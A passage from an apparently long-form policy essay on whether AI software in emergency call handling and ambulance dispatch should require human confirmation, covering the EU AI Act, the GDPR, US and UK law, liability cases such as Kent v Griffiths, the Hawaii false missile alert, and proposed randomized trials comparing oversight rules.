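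As described, though, the buttons, the profile and the counsellor all depend on the user agreeing to something, so if he stops replying, nothing happens. This is the wrong default for someone who has typed that he has taken the pills. The safety profile could fix this by letting users choose in advance what should happen if they stop replying. For example, a counsellor could ring after five minutes without a reply and call 911 if the user doesn't pick up. The user would then have consented while he was well, and a person would still decide whether to send anyone.

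## What law and professional standards require

The European Union has detailed rules on whether a service may let software send or refuse an ambulance without approval. Annex III of its 2024 AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches crews or sets their priority, or triages emergency patients. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users have extra duties.

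### Which tools count as high-risk

A tool's classification depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", so a supplier can't avoid the rules by promising that a dispatcher will always decide. The table shows some of the draft's examples.

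| Tool | Status in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker | High-risk | It helps classify the call by severity |
| Software that marks waiting calls as life-threatening | High-risk | It sorts calls, even though the call-taker decides |
| Chatbot that judges the urgency of mental-health crises | High-risk | It performs a first triage |
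| Transcription that picks out relevant keywords | Outside point 5(d) | It doesn't evaluate or classify the call |
| Weather-risk tool that helps place firefighters in advance | Inside point 5(d), but exempt | Its work is preparatory, and people evaluate and confirm it |

The cardiac-arrest detector in Copenhagen clearly belongs in the first row. The transcription tool comes close to belonging there too, because a program that highlights "gasping" on the screen does part of what a detector does.

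The exemption in the last row covers systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. Profiling includes using someone's personal data to predict aspects of their health, so a risk score for individual patients, like the one in the Swedish trial, probably can't qualify.

The Act also covers only software that "infers" how to produce its outputs, according to the definition in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Act probably doesn't cover a fixed rule that people wrote, such as one that alerts a fire station when a call-taker enters a certain code. It may therefore regulate a program that only advises a dispatcher, but not an older one that alerts a crew without anyone's approval.

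The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft isn't strictly binding but will influence regulators. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### When the duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to the summary *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the date was moved because the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance weren't ready.

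The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exempts high-risk systems that are in service before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public ambulance service that installs a detector in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply. A triage tool that is also a medical device may come under a separate set of rules, which start on 2 August 2028.

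### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and lists what those people must be able to do. The dispatch examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from the Act.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in dispatch |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the detector misses about 15% of arrests, and notice if it stops processing calls |
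| Remain aware of automation bias | Practise on replayed calls with planted errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that fewer than one in five alerts is a real arrest |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation | Cancel a crew, or send one that the software advised against |
| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch the software off without losing the callers it was talking to |

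The list in Article 14 applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article sets no minimum time for checking a recommendation and no maximum number of calls per overseer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has tried to help with its *Human oversight guideline*, and the Omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Article 14 and the user's duties.

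### No duty to confirm each dispatch

The EU's AI Act does not require a person to confirm each dispatch. Its two-person confirmation rule, in Article 14(5), applies only to the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Emergency calls are in point 5(d). Under the rule, nobody may act on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except in police and border uses where the law considers this disproportionate.

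On the ten-level scale of automation described earlier, Article 14 therefore seems to allow level 6, where a dispatcher has a fixed time to veto an action, and level 7, where the software acts and then always informs her. Level 8 is harder to defend, because a dispatcher can't reverse an assignment she doesn't know about.

Software that sends an ambulance early is easier to reconcile with Article 14 than software that closes a call, because the dispatcher can recall the ambulance. If the software tells a caller that he doesn't need help and no person sees the call, nobody can use the power to override that decision. A regulator could argue that "effective" oversight of such refusals requires a person to approve them in advance. This is an inference from the wording, and the final guidelines or a court may take a different view.

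### The dispatch centre's own duties

Most of Article 14 falls on the provider, which is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A centre that uses the system is a deployer, and a centre that builds its own tool can be both. The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*, and the main ones for dispatch are these:

- follow the provider's instructions and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
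- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- tell staff and their representatives before using the system at work;
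- tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

The duty to tell people would rule out undisclosed call analysis like the Seattle fire department's. Article 26 doesn't prescribe any wording, so a centre would have to find a way to tell callers without delaying them.

The duty to report incidents is harder to apply. Serious incidents include any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to someone's death or to serious harm to their health. If a detector with a published sensitivity of 85% misses a cardiac arrest and the patient dies, the detector has performed as described, and it isn't clear that the miss counts as a serious incident. A centre also can't report a death it never hears about, and six months of logs may be too short to follow up the patients the software rated as safe.

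The meaning of "necessary support" is also open to argument. A busy dispatcher may have all the training and authority that Article 26 requires but no time to check a recommendation, and the Act leaves the organisation of staff to the centre.

### When a score is already a decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to requiring a human decision. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing them an ambulance surely would. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

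A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a dispatcher clicks "accept". In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman who had been refused a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored her likelihood of repaying. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the bank wouldn't know how the score was made and the agency wouldn't be answerable for the decision.

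If a dispatcher nearly always follows a score, the score could be the decision in the same sense. This is an inference, since SCHUFA involved credit and two separate companies, while a dispatch centre usually runs the software and employs the dispatcher. But European data protection authorities had already said in their 2018 guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

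The Swedish dispatchers would probably pass this test. They rejected about one recommendation in five and spoke to the nurses before choosing. A call-taker who accepts 99 of 100 suggestions to refer callers to a nurse line is less likely to pass, although a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that she isn't checking them.

If Article 22 does apply, an automated decision may use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under a law with safeguards. The GDPR lets services process health data to protect the life of someone who can't consent, but this exception doesn't extend to automated decisions. A country that wanted software to refuse ambulances by itself would therefore probably have to pass a law allowing it. Sending ambulances automatically raises the same issue when they are scarce, because assigning the only available one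 to one patient is also a decision about the next patient who needs it.

The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that those changes are still under negotiation.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules are looser for most decisions but keep tight limits on those that use health data, so they probably change little for medical dispatch.

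South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, a risk management plan, and a means of explaining results. Its list of high-impact uses includes healthcare and some public services but does not name emergency calls, so whether a dispatch tool counts depends on how the authorities interpret those categories. Like the EU's Act, it requires oversight but not human approval of each decision.

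### The United States

Counties, cities and states run American 911 centres, and the federal government has little direct control over the centres. The National 911 Program, part of the Department of Transportation, coordinates and publishes guidance but doesn't regulate them. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires testing, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, which is presumed to include AI that controls safety-critical functions in emergency services. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, not to a county that buys a call-answering agent.

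Medical device law may matter more. A 2016 US statute exempts some software that advises health professionals from being treated as a medical device, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for its advice and isn't meant to rely primarily on it. A call-taker handling a call about a cardiac arrest has little time for such a review, and many American call-takers aren't health professionals. Software that tells them how ill a patient is may therefore not qualify for the exemption. The Food and Drug Administration could then regulate it, though whether it counts as a device would still depend on what the supplier says it is for.

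Some state laws apply to government AI in general. Since January 2026, Texas has required state and local agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, which would cover an AI agent on a county's non-emergency line. This requirement does not give callers the right to speak to a human.

Professional standards fill some of the gap. The National Emergency Number Association (NENA) sets the 15-second standard for answering 911 calls. A centre whose software answers immediately could appear to meet this standard while callers still wait for a person, so it should report the software's answer time and the wait for a person separately. Under a 2015 quality-assurance standard from NENA and APCO, the other main professional body, centres should review at least 2% of their calls.

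A 2% sample is small for checking software. For the 5,000 or so calls that Craighead County's agent took, the standard would mean reviewing about 100. If the agent mishandled 1% of its calls, a random sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of missing every mishandled call. Because one error in the software's instructions can affect every similar call, a centre can do better with little effort by reviewing all the calls of one type, such as car crashes, instead of a small sample of all calls.

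### Who answers for a mistake

The leading court cases on emergency calls involve human mistakes, so applying them to machine advice is again an inference. But they show which mistakes courts have awarded compensation for.

In the English case *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a doctor called an ambulance for a pregnant woman with asthma. It took about 40 minutes to arrive, though the ambulance service repeatedly said it was on its way, and she stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal held the service liable because it had accepted the call and had no good reason for the delay. The judges said a court would be more reluctant to intervene in a case about how a service allocates scarce ambulances. A patient who waited because software ranked somebody else higher might therefore find it harder to win than one whose call the software lost.

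In the New York case *DeLong v County of Erie* (1983), a woman reported a burglar, and the call-taker told her that help would come "right away" but sent the police to the wrong address. She was killed. American public bodies are often not liable for failing to protect a particular person, but the court held that the call-taker's promise had created a special duty to her. An automated agent that says help is coming could create the same duty, so a centre should control what its agent promises as carefully as what it decides.

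Giving wrong information can also be enough by itself to create liability. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable, although the receptionist had no medical role. An agent that wrongly tells a caller to file a report online is in a similar position to the receptionist.

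Police in Britain have more protection from negligence claims. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman rang 999 to say that her former partner was coming back to attack her. Her call reached a neighbouring force, which graded it for an immediate response. When that force passed on the details, it left out the threat to kill her, and South Wales Police lowered the priority. She was dead when officers arrived. The Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim but let a human rights claim go to trial. Software that summarises calls could omit the same kind of detail when passing a call from one system to another.

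An injured patient would normally sue the service rather than the dispatcher, since employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence. The question would then be whether the dispatcher acted reasonably, given what she knew. She wouldn't automatically be careless for following wrong advice or ignoring correct advice. Most of the Copenhagen alerts were false, so a dispatcher who ignored one could have had good reason. Failing to ask the caller another question about the patient's breathing would be harder to defend, because asking takes only seconds.

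People may judge a harmful decision differently depending on whether it followed or rejected an AI's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in cases where a patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed it more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, they did not similarly favour doctors who rejected it and gave standard care. If real juries judge the same way, a dispatcher has a legal reason to follow routine advice, and the system's logs would show every alert she overrode.

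The people who set up the work can also be held responsible. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court in 2007 convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent manslaughter. The company had tolerated the practice of leaving one controller alone at night. Managers who give one dispatcher more recommendations than she can check might face similar liability.

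The software's maker may also have to pay compensation. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A dispatcher's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes that person. But a single missed emergency doesn't prove a defect, because the test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. A maker that advertises its detector as catching nearly every cardiac arrest will find that test harder to meet than one that publishes how many it misses.

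## The arguments for and against requiring human confirmation

The law often lets dispatch services decide what software may do without human approval, and people in the field disagree about what the services should allow.

### Three positions

Under the strictest rule, no triage or dispatch decision takes effect until a person approves it. Intrado, the 911 network supplier, describes this as current practice. Canada's federal government similarly requires a human to make the final decision when it uses automation for its own high-impact decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes the Canadian rule while criticising the whole approach of requiring human oversight.

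An add-only rule lets software send help by itself but requires a person to confirm any decision to refuse, delay or downgrade it. No agency or professional body appears to have adopted this as a general policy. Sumter County, Florida, comes fairly close. Its 911 coordinator, Stephen Kennedy, says in the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* that software there flags words such as "shooting" during the call, so crews can leave while the call-taker is still asking questions. The account doesn't suggest that the software sends the crews itself.

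The most permissive rule, proven autonomy, lets the machine act wherever studies have shown it outperforms people, and people audit the results. Tyler Jamison, a police lieutenant writing in Police1 about a possible future, takes a similar position. He would keep dispatchers "primarily for human oversight, decision-making in unique cases" and legal compliance. Police chief Ramos, who is more cautious, expects dispatchers to supervise software that handles routine work but wants human judgement to remain central to critical decisions.

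| Decision | Confirm everything | Add-only | Proven autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a crew to a suspected cardiac arrest | Wait for a person | Act at once | Act if studies support it |
| Send a caller with a sore throat to a nurse line | Wait for a person | Wait for a person | Act if studies support it |
| Give the only free ambulance to one of two patients | Wait for a person | Wait for a person, since the other patient is delayed | Act if studies support it |
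| Tell the fifteenth caller about a crash that he may hang up | Wait for a person | Wait for a person | Act if studies support it |

The last row describes what New Orleans already does, so even that narrow system breaks two of the three rules.

### Calls nobody planned for

People can notice things that no developer foresaw. A call-taker who has never heard anyone order a pizza from 911 may still work out why a frightened woman would do it. Elish (2019) similarly argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that nobody can program an aircraft autopilot for every possible event, and that most accidents involve a combination of circumstances nobody anticipated.

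But a person can only notice problems that show up in the information she receives. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a critical tank. They inferred the level from a different tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. A dispatcher who sees only "fall, conscious, low risk" has a similar problem if the summary omits the caller's odd pauses.

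This argument supports having a person listen to the call, which is far more work than approving a recommendation. New Orleans gets over a thousand emergency calls a day, according to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026). Listening to a thousand calls at three minutes each takes 50 hours, while approving a thousand summaries at five seconds each takes less than an hour and a half. Both count as confirmation, but a dispatcher who only approves summaries has little chance of noticing anything the software missed.

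Software can also pick out an unusual call. Max Keenan, who runs the dispatch software company Aurelian, told the Independent Tribune about a power cut that led about 600 people to ring a non-emergency line within two hours. One of them depended on a medical device that had stopped working, and the software passed that caller to a 911 operator. This is a supplier's anecdote, and we can't know from it whether the software missed anyone in a similar position.

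### One fault, thousands of calls

Shortly before midnight on 9 April 2014, a counter in the software at a Colorado call-routing facility passed its limit, and the facility stopped sending 911 calls to 81 emergency call centres in seven states. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), found that over 6,600 calls never arrived during an outage of up to six hours. Nobody appears to have died. IEEE Spectrum's *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage Terrifying* attributes this partly to luck, because few people were calling at that hour and there was no severe weather.

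The case shows why people worry about putting one program in charge of every call, although no AI was involved. Suppose a centre takes 1,000 calls a day and call-takers independently get 1% of them wrong. They will make about 10 mistakes a day and almost never more than 20. Now suppose software handles the calls, with a 1% chance each day of a fault that makes it get every call wrong. On average, it will make 1,000 mistakes on one day in 100 and none on the rest. That is still an average of 10 a day, but a centre can correct 10 mistakes in a day and can't correct 1,000.

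Human mistakes repeat too. Call-takers at one centre share a script and a training course, and many of them are misled when a caller wrongly reports that a patient is breathing normally. Engineers can also correct a software fault for every caller at once, whereas retraining call-takers takes months.

Human confirmation would not have helped in 2014, because the lost calls never reached anyone who could confirm a decision. A dispatcher who sees one recommendation at a time would also struggle to notice a fault that affects all of them. An alarm that tracks totals can detect such a fault more reliably. If software normally sends 20 in every 1,000 calls to a nurse line, chance alone will rarely push that number above 33. If a faulty update doubled the rate to 40, an alarm set at 34 would go off within the first 1,000 calls about 85% of the time. The alarm would miss a fault that sent the wrong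 callers to the nurse line without changing the total, so the centre would still have to follow up individual patients.

### The missile alert in Hawaii

Hawaii's false missile alert is a useful test of the claim that involving a human prevents catastrophic errors, because a person sent it. On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across the state displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill.

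*Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis's (2018) testimony to senators as an FCC official, describes what went wrong when the state's emergency management agency ran a drill at a change of shift. The night supervisor mentioned the drill to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor thought it was for the night shift, so nobody supervised it. The recording that opened the drill included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also "this is not a drill".

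Other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise, but the officer at the alert terminal later said he had believed it was real. When the software prompted him to confirm that he wanted to send the alert, he clicked "yes", according to an FCC presentation. The confirmation step relied on the one person who was already mistaken.

McGinnis concluded that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented Hawaii's false alert. Fowlkes (2018) told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that Hawaii soon began requiring two people to approve every test and live alert. This is evidence for human confirmation, but only where the second person assesses the situation independently. An officer who had walked in late and read only "this is not a drill" might well have approved the alert too.

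A plan for correcting a false alert would also have reduced the harm, but the staff's checklist didn't include one. They realised the error quickly, yet took 13 minutes to tell the public on social media and 38 to send a correction through the alert system, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

The agency had run six missile drills in eight days before the false alert. Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reports the FCC's view that such frequent tests, without proper safeguards, had made a false alert more likely. This is another reason for a dispatch centre to plant test errors only in replayed calls, on software that can't reach a real crew.

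The FCC recommended a second person only for alerts that affect a large share of the population. Sending one ambulance does not affect that many people, but lowering a risk threshold or installing a new version of the model affects every later caller. Two people should each review the evidence before approving those changes, even at a centre that lets the software send individual ambulances by itself.

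Hawaii is only one case, and it involved a false alarm, so it can't show how often waiting for a second person to approve an alert would delay a warning that people needed.

### Who takes the blame

Another argument for confirmation is that somebody must be answerable when a patient dies. Elish's work on the "moral crumple zone" suggests that confirmation can make the wrong person answerable. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

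Elish gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

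Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover is attributed to the pilot. An escalation rule in dispatch could shift blame to the call-taker in the same way. If the software hands over a doubtful call with four seconds of warning and the call-taker makes the wrong decision, the software's record would still show a correct escalation.

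In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided that the company was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking away from the road, but she was the only person convicted.

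Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a pattern and did not measure how often it occurs. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Before the story became public, investigators had already traced the fault, which the technicians could not have seen.

The Hawaii false alert falls somewhere in between. The officer who sent it lost his job, but so did others above him, including the agency's administrator, who resigned. According to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, the state's inquiry blamed "insufficient management controls, poor computer software design, and human factors". The officer also had more control than the people in Elish's cases, since the alert would not have gone out if he hadn't clicked.

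A service can hold someone accountable without requiring a dispatcher to approve each decision. It can name the manager who set the risk threshold and the one who decided how many calls each dispatcher would check. When a dispatcher does approve a decision, the service can also record how long she had and what she could see, so that an investigator can tell whether she was careless or had no chance to check it properly.

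### A human voice

April Heinze, a vice president of the professional body NENA, told the Independent Tribune that someone reporting an emergency should hear a reassuring, competent and empathetic human voice. This argument for keeping people on 911 does not depend on accuracy. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* makes the same argument and adds that no model can read a panicked caller's tone.

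Jamison, on the other hand, quotes a venture capitalist who thinks chatbots are already more empathetic than doctors. Neither article cites a study of 911 callers. Heinze's argument would hold even if such a study found that programs sound kinder, because a person may still reasonably want to speak to another person.

Heinze's argument, though, concerns who talks to the caller, whereas a confirmation rule governs who approves the decision. A call-taker can comfort a man whose mother has collapsed while software sends the ambulance, and she may do it better if she isn't also typing. A service could also follow a confirmation rule without meeting Heinze's concern, by letting a program conduct the whole conversation and having a dispatcher who never speaks to the caller approve the result.

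She also accepts exceptions. She says that during a wildfire or a major crash, a centre could let software screen every call from the area, much as New Orleans does. Most callers in a surge would otherwise hear a recording or a ringing tone, and would reach a person only if they stayed on the line.

### Delay, formality and bad overrides

The simplest argument against requiring confirmation is that some patients will die waiting for it. This argument is strong for cardiac arrest but weak for most other calls, as England's trial of longer call assessments suggests. Delay is therefore a good reason to exempt a short list of conditions rather than abolish the requirement.

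Green offers a more fundamental criticism. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, since they follow bad advice and override good advice. Yet he also found that the policies make flawed tools look safe, so agencies adopt software that they would otherwise have had to justify, and blame for its mistakes shifts to front-line staff. He told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi 2025, in *Green*).

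Green wants an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before it adopts a tool. The public would then review and approve the plan. He doesn't conclude that software should run unsupervised.

One reply is that oversight in dispatch isn't always a formality, since the Swedish dispatchers did override the tool and still chose better with it than without it. Green's alternative also relies on human judgment, because officials must assess a supplier's evidence, often while short-staffed and eager to buy. However, they have weeks to assess it, whereas a dispatcher has seconds to decide.

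The Swedish trial also provides the best evidence that overrides lower accuracy, but this is an after-the-fact estimate that covers only low-priority patients. It is enough to justify a dispatch service testing a policy that allows fewer overrides, but far too weak to justify forbidding them.

Nobody appears to have tested the requirement for human confirmation. A person made every decision in both randomized dispatch trials, and the 2025 and 2026 trials that gave physicians planted errors also had no group in which the machine acted alone.

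### Refusing help and sending too much

Supporters of an add-only rule think, with good reason, that it is worse for a machine to wrongly refuse an ambulance than to wrongly send one. A caller who is told he doesn't need help may stop looking for it, when he could have asked a neighbour to drive him to hospital. In that case the service has left him worse off than if he had never rung. A patient who waits longer because an ambulance was wrongly sent elsewhere also loses something, but she hasn't been misled about whether she needs help.

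People who judge a policy only by its total harm will answer that both patients may die. The harm to the second patient is harder to see because her records show a slow response but no wrong decision. On this view, an add-only rule doesn't avoid harm to patients, because when no ambulances are spare, every needless run delays help for someone else, even though nobody chose to make that person wait.

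A trial can't settle which harm is morally worse, but it can find out whether the hidden harm exists. A region could assign weeks at random to one of two rules:

- **Comparison groups:** in add-only weeks, software sends an ambulance as soon as the estimated risk passes a threshold, and a dispatcher can recall it. In the other weeks, the same recommendation waits for her approval.
- **Outcome:** deaths within 30 days among everyone who called, reported separately for callers the software didn't flag.
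- **Stopping rule:** an independent board compares deaths every six months and stops the trial if the difference has a p-value below 0.001. It also stops if unflagged patients with life-threatening conditions wait on average a minute longer in add-only weeks over any three months.

The trial would have to be large. If 5% of callers die within 30 days, detecting a fall to 4.8% takes about 183,000 callers in each group, and more once the analysis accounts for similarities between calls in the same week. A service the size of Copenhagen's would need nearly three years. The add-only rule would lose much of its appeal if deaths among unflagged callers rose. Otherwise, a service could adopt the rule without deciding which harm is worse.

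### Ideal staffing and actual staffing

Defenders of confirmation tend to assume a rested call-taker who meets the 15-second target in NENA's *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*, while supporters of automation worry about callers left on hold. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, shares the second concern in *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*. It points out that when calls surge and staff are short, every call joins the same queue regardless of urgency, and that software could sort them by urgency.

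Software for emergency decisions should be compared with the service as it is now, because a caller on hold tonight depends on tonight's staffing. Over several years, however, this comparison weakens the case for hiring, since the software looks better the worse a city staffs its centre. Jamison lists a reduced need for extra personnel among the benefits, and cites the payments company Klarna, which used chatbots to do the work of 700 agents. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again in 2025, after its chief executive said that quality had suffered.

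A trial on this point needs a group that most studies would leave out, a centre with enough people. It could assign shifts at random:

- **Comparison groups:** normal staffing with human confirmation of every decision; normal staffing with software handling one narrow type of call alone; and enough extra staff to meet the 15-second standard, with human confirmation.
- **Outcome:** the time from the first ring to the right decision, for calls that prove to be life-threatening. Callers who hang up must count, or the busiest shifts will look better than they were.
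- **Stopping rule:** the software group ends for good if two seriously mishandled calls in one week have the same cause. Otherwise the trial runs for a number of shifts fixed in advance.

Training new dispatchers takes too long for a trial, so the extra staff would have to come from overtime or a neighbouring centre. If they were tired, the trial would understate the benefit of proper hiring. If software did better than human confirmation at normal staffing but worse than confirmation on fully staffed shifts, the city would know that software was cheaper but worse than adding staff, and could calculate the difference in cost.

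### How much proof autonomy needs

People who agree that a system may decide alone once it is proven reliable can still disagree about what counts as proof. As with the calibration checks described earlier, following up 1,000 refused callers without finding a missed emergency only just rules out a miss rate of 3 in 1,000. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service has to follow up about 30,000 refused callers without finding a miss.

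A supporter of confirmation can always ask for more. The best answer to her comes from Green, since nobody has shown that human confirmation meets such a standard either. Both arrangements should therefore face the same test on the same calls, for example those that the software confidently rates as suitable for a nurse line:

- **Comparison groups:** software refers the caller by itself; a call-taker sees the software's recommendation and decides; or a call-taker decides without seeing it. Chance determines which group each call joins.
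- **Outcome:** the share of referred callers who needed an ambulance. Clinicians judge this from hospital and ambulance records without knowing who made the decision. A nurse rings every referred caller within ten minutes, so that a miss doesn't go uncorrected, but it still counts as a miss. The trial also has to count needless ambulances, or a call-taker could score perfectly by referring nobody.
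- **Stopping rule:** if call-takers normally refer 10 in every 1,000 wrongly, the software group stops when it reaches 20 wrong referrals within any block of 1,000. This would stop software that is as good as the call-takers in fewer than 1% of blocks, and software that refers 25 in 1,000 wrongly in about 87%.

The size of the trial depends on how much worse than call-takers the software is allowed to be. If 10 in 1,000 of the call-takers' referrals are wrong, ruling out 5 extra wrong referrals per 1,000 takes about 4,900 referred callers in each group, and ruling out 1 extra takes about 122,000. A large city could finish the smaller trial within a year or two. The larger one would need many centres running the same software, and if the supplier replaced its model halfway through, it would have to show that the earlier results still applied.
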